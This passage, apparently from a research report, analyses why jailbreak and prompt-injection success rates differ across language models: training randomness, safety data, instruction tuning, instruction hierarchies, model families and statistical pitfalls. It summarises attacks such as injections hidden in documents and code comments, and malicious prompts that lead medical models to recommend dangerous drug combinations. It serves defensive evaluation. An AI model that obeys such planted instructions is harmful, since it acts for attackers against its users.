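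To check the correction, Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of these twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the computers divided the work. Each new model had a corrected correlation of almost exactly 1 with its original, as it should if the correction works.

The table gives the averages for all 150 models.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over | Leads between templates reversed |
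|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A prompt is "reliable" if it succeeds at least nine times in ten on the first model, and it carries over if it does the same on the second. The last column gives the share of attack template pairs whose order reverses on the second model, counting only pairs whose success rates differ by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first.

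Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three correlations had the same order in all 25 recipes. If each prompt's success rate is a sum of separate contributions, the correlations imply that about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, 3% comes from the data recipe, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the order of the post-training examples.

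The common part is large because some prompts work on almost every model and others on almost none. Chang and colleagues removed much of it using 1,212 *HarmBench* prompts, each placing one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, they estimated the overall strength of every template and the overall difficulty of every request, then subtracted both. This left the model's particular response to each pairing of template and request. These remainders correlated at 0.946 between copies of the same run, 0.421 between different runs on the same data, and 0.365 between runs on different data recipes. The pretraining run therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the remainders, and the data recipe for about 6%.

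The ranking of attacks changes too. The template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs when both models were copies of the same pretraining run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs on the same data. Picking one of the 91 templates at random would match about 1% of the time, so a test on one run still helps to predict the best template on another. Each template's rate is based on only 5 to 24 prompts, so when the top templates have similar rates, chance can easily change which one ranks first.

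Most jailbreaks that work well on one training run also work on others. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that succeeded most often on one run and tried them on another run with the same data, where they succeeded 93% as often. An attacker would therefore lose little by reusing prompts developed on one run, but an evaluator who tested only the best template from the first run could easily miss the best one for the second.

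A model's pattern of weaknesses is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one copy of each run as a reference and matched the other copies to the reference with the most similar pattern. All 75 matches were correct, and matches based on only 50 random prompts were correct 98% of the time. The pattern also reflects the training data, but much less strongly. They identified the data recipe of a run outside the reference set in 24 of 50 cases, compared with 2 expected by chance.

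### The same seed gives a different model

Recording a model's random seed does not appear to be enough to explain its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run twice with the same seed, data and settings, starting from identical parameter values. The finished models correlated with the original and with each other at an average of only 0.844. This is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for copies of one run.

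Repeated runs with the same seed began to diverge at the first training step. In a short test, the parameters differed by a few parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. A likely cause is that graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. By the end of full training, the distance between the original run and its first repeat was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

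The researchers also trained one model that shared only its initial parameter values with the original run, and another that shared only the order of the text. Neither kind of sharing detectably increased the correlation.

Part of the difference between models therefore cannot be explained by their properties. Two models with the same size, data, training method and seed would still fail on different prompts. In a meta-regression, this part remains in *u*ᵢ, the unexplained difference between models, however many moderators researchers add.

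The unexplained part of the differences in average success rates may be small. The pretraining run and the order of post-training together produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, or 0.14 on the log-odds scale. The corresponding variance is about 1% of that between the twelve models in the section on chance, so random differences of this size would leave most of the variance for moderators such as model size to potentially explain.

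Randomness in training matters more when researchers compare similar models or study a particular attack. Some of the model-by-attack interactions described earlier could be accidents of one training run. Outside researchers can't check this because they don't have a second training run of the same commercial model. Someone deploying a model needs to know about its weaknesses even if they are accidental, but researchers may be wrong to attribute those weaknesses to the developer's data or methods.

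### Changing the safety data

The finding that the data recipe plays a small role applies only to pretraining data. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples used in instruction tuning, about 13% of the data for that stage, with the same number from other public collections. They used the same three pretraining runs as before, which all shared one data recipe.

The average ASR fell from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise. On two other recipes, it fell from about 52% to 36% on one and 38% on the other. These falls of 14 to 24 points are large compared with the standard deviation of 5 points among the original 150 models.

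The judge's labels overstated the largest fall in attack success. Two of the researchers labelled responses from four of the original models by hand and counted about 30% as successful attacks. The judge's error rates after the change imply that the true rate had fallen to about 20%. The safety data still made a substantial difference, but the fall was closer to 10 points than the 24 based on the judge's labels.

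The new safety data also changed which prompts succeeded. Prompt success correlated at 0.558 between models with the same pretraining run but different safety data, compared with 0.811 between models with different runs but the same safety data. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the first correlation would be higher, and they limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

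Most of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390. On the *HarmBench* jailbreaks, it was still 0.821. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, so those models had been trained on similar attacks. With the replacement data, copies of the same run again correlated much more closely (0.966) than different runs did (0.788).

The shares of variance in the first table therefore depend on what the experiment varied. If half of the 150 models had received the new safety data and attack success rates against them had fallen by 15 points, the new data would have accounted for about 70% of the variance between models on the judge's scale. The shares of the data recipe and the pretraining run would then have been smaller.

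### Small models and refusals

All the models had at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Computing time is the main obstacle to testing larger ones. One pretraining run at this size took about 745 processor-hours, and Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 for each run of a 7-billion-parameter model on an older type of processor.

The experiment was also repeated on one recipe with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and the trend with model size depended on what the judge counted as a success. The gap between the correlation for copies of one run and the correlation for different runs was 0.204 at 150 million, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which might suggest that the run has less influence in larger models. When the judge counted only harmful answers as successes, the gap instead rose from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest.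 These trends can't reliably predict the gap in models hundreds of times larger.

The main outcome measured whether a model refused, not whether its answer was harmful. A small model may fail to refuse and then give a useless answer, which would still count as a successful attack. WildGuard also missed many refusals. In an audit of 400 responses, the researchers agreed with only 53% of those it had labeled successful attacks, and correcting for this lowered the average attack success rate of the 150 models from 53% to 28%.

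Judge errors could also inflate the similarity between copies of one run, because copies tend to write nearly identical responses and the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check, the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for copies and 0.479 for different runs. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so the judge did not create the effect, though the true gap could be much smaller than the one measured with the judge's labels.

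The 25 recipes also come from only five groups of source datasets, and many are filtered versions or mixtures of the same text. They cover common choices about pretraining data, but a dataset with very different content might change a model's weaknesses more.

### Larger comparisons of image classifiers

Researchers have compared many more image classifiers, trained on a much wider range of data. An attack on a classifier succeeds if changing the picture makes the program name the wrong object. This doesn't involve a failure to refuse, so the results don't transfer directly to jailbreaks, but researchers face the same problem of separating the effect of training data from the effects of other model properties.

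*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It used six groups of alterations, including changed colours, geometric patterns laid over the picture and artistic versions of the objects. The ASR was the share of images that a model classified correctly before the alteration but incorrectly after it.

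Each tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.16 percentage points in the ASR. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, that amounts to about 13 points. But larger models also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two. When the researchers included both in the regression, the results were:

| Tenfold increase in | Change in ASR, considered alone | Change in ASR, considered together |
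|---|---|---|
| Training images | -3.16 points | -0.46 points |
| Parameters | -13.39 points | -12.53 points |

Most of the apparent benefit of more data disappears once the regression accounts for model size, leaving an effect of about 2 points over the whole range. A study of language models that recorded the amount of training data but not the number of parameters could also mistake the effect of model size for an effect of data.

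The number of images may also be a poor measure of the data. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an ASR of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models of roughly similar size, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, were almost as robust. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the quality of DINOv2's data, but the models also used different training methods, so the comparison can't show that careful selection was the cause. However, among CLIP models with the same architecture, which learn from captioned images, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust.

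### Robustness at equal accuracy

An older study of image classifiers addressed another problem: a model may do well on difficult images simply because it is better at recognising images in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. They introduced effective robustness, which measures how much better a model does on a changed test than its accuracy on the standard test would predict:

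effective robustness = acc₂ - β(acc₁).

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the changed test minus the accuracy predicted from its standard test score, using a line fitted to ordinary models. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests. But if ordinary models with those starting scores usually fall to 68% and 80%, the first model's effective robustness is +7 percentage points and the second's is -4.

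On a newly collected version of the standard test, ordinary models' accuracy on the old images predicted their accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. Most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise accuracy above such predictions when the images changed in natural ways. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped with several kinds of change, and it did not always work. Some of the best models trained on extra data beat the prediction for the new images by 1 to 2 points. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one beat the prediction by 1.1 points and the other fell 0.2 points below it, so the benefit depended on more than the data.

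A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate. Some models trained on deliberately altered images scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction on one set of video frames. But for one common architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the same frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared each model with a version without the special training, and considered a technique useful only if it improved on both measures.

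Researchers could apply the same idea to jailbreaks by using the success rate of plain harmful requests to predict the success rate under attack. Most of the twelve models in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* would lie fairly close to the resulting line, since the jailbreak prompts raised their log-odds of success by fairly similar amounts. If researchers used test scores as the baseline instead, the four Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues found unusually hard to attack would stand out.

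## What do instruction tuning and safety training change?

Instruction tuning can make a model follow instructions from an attacker as well as from its user. Safety training counteracts this by teaching models to refuse and, in newer models, to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Instruction tuning can therefore raise the attack success rate (ASR) while safety training can lower it, and the balance between these effects differs between jailbreaks and prompt injections.

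### Ability and obedience

An attack succeeds only if the model is able to do what the attacker wants and then does it:

P(success) = P(able) × P(obeys, if able).

A base model, which has only been pretrained, may continue the text of a request instead of acting on it, or fail to write a command in the format a tool requires. Instruction tuning raises both factors, while safety training lowers the second factor.

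Training a model to refuse works against jailbreaks because they contain harmful requests. Many injections contain instructions for ordinary actions, such as forwarding an email, which the model should do for its user but not because of text on a web page. To resist these, a model has to learn which sources to obey. The table uses invented numbers for an injection that requests an ordinary action.

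| Training so far | Able | Obeys, if able | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Plus instruction tuning | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Plus refusal of harmful requests | 95% | 85% | 81% |
| Plus priority between sources | 95% | 8% | 8% |

The base model and the fully trained model have the same ASR for opposite reasons. A meta-regression that recorded only whether a model was tuned would show that tuning greatly increases ASR if the tuned models resembled the third row, and that it has no effect if they resembled the fourth. For a jailbreak, refusal training would already have lowered the ASR in the third row, so the coefficient for tuning could be negative.

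### Eight base models and their tuned versions

Some developers release both the base and tuned versions of a model. These share their size, design and pretraining, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing unrelated models. Three studies from 2026 tested eight such pairs with prompt injections.

| Study | Model | Base | Tuned | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Render Before Reading* | Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | +4.5 |
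| *Render Before Reading* | InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | +4.0 |
| *Render Before Reading* | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | +1.2 |
| *Render Before Reading* | InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | +0.3 |
| *Hidden in the Comments* | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 87.7% | 85.0% | -0.2 |
| *Hidden in the Comments* | Qwen2.5-7B | 88.4% | 84.7% | -0.3 |
| *Hidden in the Comments* | Granite 4.0 3B | 92.3% | 84.1% | -0.8 |
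| *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 28% | -1.6 |

After tuning, the odds of a successful injection rose in four pairs and fell in the other four. The average change of +0.9, equivalent to more than doubling the odds, doesn't show this split. Differences between the tasks may explain it.

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in documents and counted an attack as successful if the model produced a working call to the tool the attacker named. A base model may be unable to write such a call, so its low rate doesn't necessarily mean that it resists the instruction. All eight rates are multiples of 1/42. If each comes from 42 trials, InternVL3.5-38B's successes rose only from 21 to 24, which could be chance.

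Zhang and colleagues also trained three models further on 12,379 harmless instructions, each presented as a picture of text. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of injections hidden in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on every model. This is the most direct evidence that learning to follow instructions makes injections work better. The experiment had no comparison group trained on the same instructions as ordinary text, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the pictures and how much from the extra training in general.

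In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model played a customer service agent, and the attacker tried to make it abandon that role. Complying only required writing text, which a base model can already do, so tuning had less ability to add. Compliance fell from 65% in the base model to 28% in the tuned one. In both versions, a simple classifier could perfectly separate attacks from ordinary questions using the model's internal activity at the first layer. Tuning apparently changed how the model responded to attacks without changing whether it detected them. However, the ordinary questions were easy to tell apart from the attacks, and the results come from a single pair of models.

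In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) gave each model 700 unfinished web programs in which a comment asked for an insecure feature. Tuning made only a small difference to attack success, for two reasons. Base models were already able to comply, because completing code is close to what they do in pretraining. The prompt also told the model to complete the parts that such comments marked, so obeying the comment was part of the user's request, and even a model that ranked its sources of instructions perfectly would have had little reason to ignore it.

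Munir and colleagues also compared all ten models in their study. Attack success averaged 86.5% on the four base models and 84.5% on the six tuned models. They used an equivalence test, which passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand, here 10 points either way. The interval ran from -5.5 to +9.5 points, so the test passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 5 points. Within the Granite pair, the interval for the reduction ran from 5.3 to 11.0 points, so tuning seemed to help that model a little.

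Studies of unrelated models also link better instruction following to greater vulnerability. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), injections succeeded every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and about four to ten times less often on models trained for a single task. The models whose output came closest to the reference answers were also the easiest to hijack. However, the models tested were old or small, and they differed in many ways besides their ability to follow instructions.

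All current commercial models are tuned, so whether a model was tuned cannot explain why attack success differs among them. The useful moderator is what the tuning taught. Across the ten models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, success ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and 5.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 75% for GPT-5.4 mini and 100% for Grok 4.3. *RAISED* (2026), which tests a training method against injection, also reports that attack success before any defence varied widely among tuned models from Google and Nvidia and was low for Qwen3.8-27B.

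### Training in which instructions to obey

An instruction hierarchy is a rule for settling conflicts between messages. In OpenAI's version, system messages have the highest priority, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and tool outputs such as web pages and search results. The model follows each message only as far as it is compatible with those of higher priority.

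In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-priority instructions. Each task had a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a program that checked whether the response followed it. A second language model wrote a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it using the result. GPT-5-Mini was then trained on the rule and the final message together. Some tasks contained requests that only looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini could not do well by refusing everything.

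| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to human attackers who adapt | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score on difficult science questions | 83% | 83% |

Against human attackers, the ASR fell from 36.2% to 11.8%, or by 1.4 in log-odds. Tau was about 1.2 for the twelve models in the section on chance, so one round of training changed this model's result by about as much as models typically differ. Because the two versions differ only in this training, it very probably caused the change. But the experiment covers only one model, and the training did not help with every kind of conflict. When system and developer messages disagreed, the model followed the right one 86% of the time both before and after training.

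The training tasks did not include jailbreaks, because a simple program cannot judge them reliably. Unsafe behaviour fell anyway when the system message contained a safety policy. The policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between the system message and the user's message, which the model had learned to resolve. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models trained to reason about the relationship between messages before answering. Success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections both fell by up to 20 percentage points. Such training should give the moderator a negative sign for both types of attack, whereas refusal training alone may do so only for jailbreaks.

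According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a reasoning model can still break the hierarchy by overlooking an instruction, ranking the instructions wrongly, or reasoning correctly and then giving an answer that doesn't match. Better ranking would not help a model that overlooked a rule from earlier in a long conversation. Guo and colleagues add that when a model is unable to follow an instruction, it can seem to have ranked that instruction too low. For example, a model that counts badly will break a rule requiring exactly 1,000 words even without an attack. They kept their rules easy to follow for this reason.

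### Three training methods compared

Developers use several methods for instruction tuning and safety training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model, directly training the language model to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

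*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven open models trained with these methods, none larger than 8 billion parameters. It used 520 harmful requests, four kinds of attack, and an optional template that told the model how to begin its answer. Another language model scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The table shows the results for an attack that encodes the request.

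| Target model | Method | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-SFT | SFT | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral-CAI | SFT | 85% | 0% |
| Vicuna | SFT | 8% | 0% |
| Zephyr-DPO | SFT, then DPO | 12% | under 1% |
| Mistral-Anthropic | DPO | 8% | under 1% |
| Llama 2 | SFT and RLHF | 23% | under 1% |
| Llama 3 | SFT and RLHF | 2% | 0% |

The two Zephyr models make the closest comparison, because the DPO version is the SFT version after a further round of training. With the template, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the SFT version and 12% on the DPO version. The rates were much lower under a second judge, at 58% and 0.9%, but the DPO version still had the lower rate. Even plain requests with the template succeeded 80% of the time on the SFT version and 20% on the DPO version, so the extra training did more than block one attack.

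This comparison does not show that DPO is a safer method than SFT, because the extra round of training also added new data. Vicuna, which had only supervised training, was as resistant to this attack as the DPO models and more resistant than Llama 2. Both RLHF models come from Meta, so any advantage they have could be due to Meta's data. The experiment by Chang and colleagues showed that changing the safety examples can greatly change the success rate even when the training method stays the same.

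The difference between the methods also depended on the template. Without it, the encoding attack failed on nearly all requests for every model, perhaps because models this small decode such text badly. Removing the template narrowed the gap between the two Zephyr models' attack success rates for an attack that uses emotional pressure, from 85% versus 9% to 49% versus 23%. It reversed their order for an attack that tries many random variations of a request, to 36% for the SFT version and 51% for the DPO version.

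That reversal is uncertain because the paper's figures for this attack conflict. One table gives the DPO version a rate of 34% and another gives 85%, under what appear to be identical settings. All the requests also came from one collection. The study supports the conclusion that the effect of training depends on the prompt more strongly than it supports any ranking of the three methods.

### Developer and release date as substitutes

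Outside researchers rarely know how a company trained a commercial model, so they often use its developer or release date as a substitute for those details. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a toolkit for testing jailbreaks and defences, and used it to run 19 attacks on 49 models. They used one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to help write the attacks on every target. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the response the maximum harm score of 10.

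Newer models were not consistently safer, and attack success rates varied more among them than among older ones. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally had lower rates than open models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were below 3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and the smallest Qwen3 models were above 20%. Larger models tended to be safer within a generation, but Qwen3 sometimes did worse than the older Qwen2.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that safety takes deliberate work and that larger or newer models are not automatically safer.

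Their data fit that conclusion, but developers also differ in pretraining data, model design and, for hosted models, possibly filters outside the model. The strict scoring may also have made weak models look more resistant than they are. All these models are now old, but the range of results among the ten newer models in *Render Before Reading* suggests that a recent release date still doesn't guarantee resistance, at least to prompt injection.

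An experiment on moral judgements shows how strongly behaviour can vary with model family. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models from six families play 100 characters. Each model answered a 30-item questionnaire ten times in each role, rating every item from 0 to 5. Robustness was the inverse of the average standard deviation of the repeated answers, so a model scored higher the less its ratings of each item varied within a role.

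A model's family accounted for 96% of the variance in the logarithm of robustness, and size had no apparent effect. With 15 models in six families, grouping them at random would account for about 36% on average (5/14), so chance cannot explain the result. The Claude models were about 30 times as robust as those from DeepSeek, xAI (the maker of Grok) and Meta. Family also accounted for 54% of the variance in how far a model's answers shifted from one character to another, but that could be chance (*p* = 0.14).

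Costa and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to post-training. That is plausible, but models in a family usually share much of their pretraining too. More importantly, the study did not attack the models, so it did not measure attack success. Consistent answers are not necessarily safe, since a model that complied with the same jailbreak every time would be perfectly consistent.

### Incapacity mistaken for robustness

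A model that cannot carry out an attacker's instructions will have a low ASR even without safety training. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case among models that gave treatment advice on about 200 patient notes. One attack put malicious instructions in the prompt, and another trained the model on harmful examples. The table shows how often three models of the same size recommended a dangerous combination of drugs.

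| Target model | No attack | Malicious prompt | Harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 2.0% | 65.2% | 80.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.5% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 2.5% | 11.4% | 74.1% |

Yang and colleagues traced the odd results of PMC-Llama, a medical model, to difficulty in parsing instructions. It would look by far the safest if judged by the malicious prompt alone, but harmful training, which does not rely on the model understanding a malicious prompt, worked almost as well on it as on the others. Its answers to legitimate requests also suggest that it had difficulty with instructions. It recommended a vaccine in 36% of cases at first and in 89% after further training on good examples. In a regression, this lack of ability would have appeared as a protective effect of medical training.

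*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* took its attacks from real web pages. It tested 100 planted instructions on 13 models, with four ways of presenting each page, for a total of 5,200 runs. The model's task was always to summarise the page. When the page was given as HTML, 20.3% of runs ended in an error, and 25.8% did when it was given as the server's full raw response, usually because the page was too long for the model. With plain text, 0.7% of runs ended in an error.

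The obvious remedy is to divide the number of successes by the number of runs the model completed, as the last column of the table does with the published counts.

| Target models | Runs | Errors | ASR, all runs | ASR, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 195 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 284 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 144 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Closed | 800 | 31 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

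The correction changes little here, and most of the difference between page formats remains. The ASR for HTML rises only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, compared with 3.9% for plain text, so errors were not the main reason that attacks in HTML seldom worked. However, small models were the easiest to attack and the most likely to fail on long pages, so they are underrepresented among the completed HTML runs. A fairer comparison would use the same models and pages in both formats. The correction matters more for individual models that rarely or never produce a summary.

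Removing errors would not have solved the problem with PMC-Llama, which did produce answers. A stricter remedy is a control run, in which a legitimate user asks for the same action that the attacker wants. Researchers then calculate the ASR only for the actions that the model completed in the control run. This estimates the second factor in the equation at the start of the section, the probability that a model obeys if it is able to. Two invented models show the difference it can make:

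| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions tested | 100 | 100 |
| Completed for a legitimate user | 95 | 20 |
| Completed for the attacker | 19 | 10 |
| ASR, all actions | 19% | 10% |
| ASR, actions the model can complete | 20% | 50% |

Model B looks about half as vulnerable as model A, yet it obeys the attacker in half of the cases where it is able to do what the attacker asks. If a new version of B became more capable without better safety training, its ASR could rise well above A's. Someone deploying the current version still needs to know its overall ASR of 10%, so a study should report both that figure and the rate among cases where the model is able to comply. The actions that B can complete are probably easier than most of A's, so it is best to compare the two models on actions that both can complete. Controlling for ability in the same way would show how much of Qwen3.5-9B's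 rise from 2.4% to 69.0% came from a new ability to call tools.

For jailbreaks, it is harder to check a model's ability by giving it the plain request, because a safety-trained model should refuse even if it could answer well. Researchers can instead use harmless tasks of similar difficulty, or test a copy of the model after removing its ability to refuse.

Attack success rates should include refusals in the total number of attempts, because safety training is meant to produce them, but blocks by a provider's software should be counted separately. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus with text, the hosting service rejected all 56 prompts built from one of seven templates before they reached the model. The published success rate of 50.5%, which matches 198 successes in 392 attempts, describes the service that customers use. Counting only the 336 prompts that reached the model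 would give 58.9%, a better measure of what the model's training achieved.

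## Can a pattern across models show cause or predict a new model?

If a meta-regression shows that attacks succeed less often on larger models, a developer may ask whether making a model larger would cause it to be safer. A buyer may only want to predict how vulnerable an untested large model is, which requires the pattern to hold for one more model. Both have reason for caution, because studies of attacks cover few models, many of those models are related, and attackers can adapt their methods to each one.

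### Few models and many properties

The handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, recommends at least ten studies for each characteristic in a meta-regression. If each target model counts as a study, a comparison of twelve models can examine only one characteristic. Even ten models can be too few when a characteristic is unevenly distributed. If only one of the twelve models had a certain type of safety training, the coefficient for that training would depend on that one model.

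The number ten is a convention. In a 2022 mailing-list discussion titled *rule of thumb miminum number of studies per factor level meta-regression*, a contributor knew of no empirical support for it and suspected that it came from similar rules in other fields. But some limit is needed because meaningless properties can easily look like moderators, as the section on chance showed. The table extends that calculation to shorter and longer lists of properties. It assumes that the twelve models are unrelated and that the properties are random numbers.

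| Meaningless properties tried | Chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level | Variance that the best one typically explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 38% |

Researchers could easily find twenty properties to try. Besides size and release date, there are the developer's country, the licence, the number of languages, the maximum prompt length and the score on any of a dozen benchmarks. Putting several into one regression doesn't help, because five properties unrelated to attack success would together explain, by chance, an average of 45% (5/11) of the variance between twelve models.

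The best protection is to choose one or two moderators before seeing the results, each for a reason based on other evidence. The Cochrane handbook warns that a link between studies' results and their year of publication is seldom informative in itself. The same is true of a link between attack success and a model's release date. If researchers notice a pattern after seeing the results, they can report it as a hypothesis and test it on other models.

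In a 2004 paper, Higgins and Thompson recommend a permutation test before anyone claims a significant moderator. Researchers leave the success rates in place, shuffle the sets of properties among the models thousands of times, and record the strongest association in each shuffle. A finding is significant if it is stronger than 95% of these. Researchers search the same list of properties in every shuffle, so the test accounts for how many properties they tried. A study may still be too small to produce a significant result. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those, the actual division and its mirror image, separate the groups equally well. Even a property that perfectly separated the three safest models from the other three would therefore have a *p*-value of 10%.

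### Related models

Related models add less information than unrelated ones, as in the test of 36 models, and a formula shows how much less. Suppose *n* models belong to families of *m* models each, and the true log-odds of attack success for two models in the same family have a correlation of *r*. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated models that would estimate the average equally well:

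*n*/(1 + (*m* - 1)*r*).

For twelve models in three families of four, with a correlation of 0.7 between models in the same family, the effective sample size is 12/(1 + 3 × 0.7), or 3.9. The twelve models provide about as much information as four unrelated models, and the standard error of their average is about 1.8 times what a calculation that ignored the families would give. Testing 40 models from each of the three families would raise the effective sample size only to 4.2, while twelve models from six families of two would raise it to about seven.

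The same discount applies to any moderator that is constant within a family, such as a developer's policy on safety training. It doesn't apply to one that varies within families, such as size, because comparing two models from the same family cancels out what they share. If their correlation is 0.7, the difference between them has only 30% of the variance of the difference between two unrelated models. The same twelve models can therefore be a poor sample for comparing developers but a good one for comparing sizes.

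The correlation of 0.7 is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate of the correlation for attack success. Evidence from other tasks suggests that models are related in ways that aren't apparent from their names. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. In a larger set of 349 models, agreement was higher for pairs with the same developer or underlying design. It was also higher for pairs of accurate models, even after accounting for developer and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

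Models from different leading developers are not independent of one another either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model across 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. These figures measure whether models go wrong on the same questions, not whether attacks succeed equally often on different models, so they can't replace *r* in the formula. But they show that treating each developer as a separate family may not be enough.

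Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers, can make models from different developers vulnerable to more of the same jailbreaks, even if the imitated answers are all to harmless questions. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from three families and found that jailbreaks carried over more reliably between models that represented harmless text in similar ways. They then trained some models on another family's answers to harmless questions. This made the models more similar, and jailbreaks carried over between them more often.

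Linguists have long faced the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem. Languages share features because they descend from a common ancestor or because their speakers were in contact, much as models share a base model or learn from each other's output. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes an apparent link, probably a statistical artifact, between a linguistic feature and a non-linguistic one.

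The usual remedy is to add a family-level random effect to the meta-regression:

*y*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ + *g*_f + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *g*_f is the amount by which all the models in family *f* differ from the average, and *u*ᵢ is now what distinguishes model *i* from its relatives. The correlation within families is the variance of *g* divided by the combined variance of *g* and *u*. Researchers can instead keep the simpler regression and use clustered standard errors, which allow the errors within a family to be correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines random effects and clustering for benchmark questions, using six models and 1,497 questions grouped into 14 subjects. In a study of moderators, model families would replace the subjects.

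Both remedies need many families. With only three, researchers would have to estimate the variance of *g* from three values, and clustered standard errors would usually be too small. Distillation can also make a model belong partly to two families. Researchers could instead let the correlation between two models depend on how similar they are, as linguists do with family trees of languages.

### Properties that move together

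Two properties are confounded if researchers can't separate their effects. The Cochrane handbook gives the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where success might be strongly linked to the age of the sibling who donates the marrow. That link probably reflects the patient's own age, because siblings tend to be of similar age. Among language models, size, release date, developer and safety effort are often as closely linked as siblings' ages.

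If two moderators have a correlation of ρ, including both in a regression multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by about

1/√(1 - ρ²).

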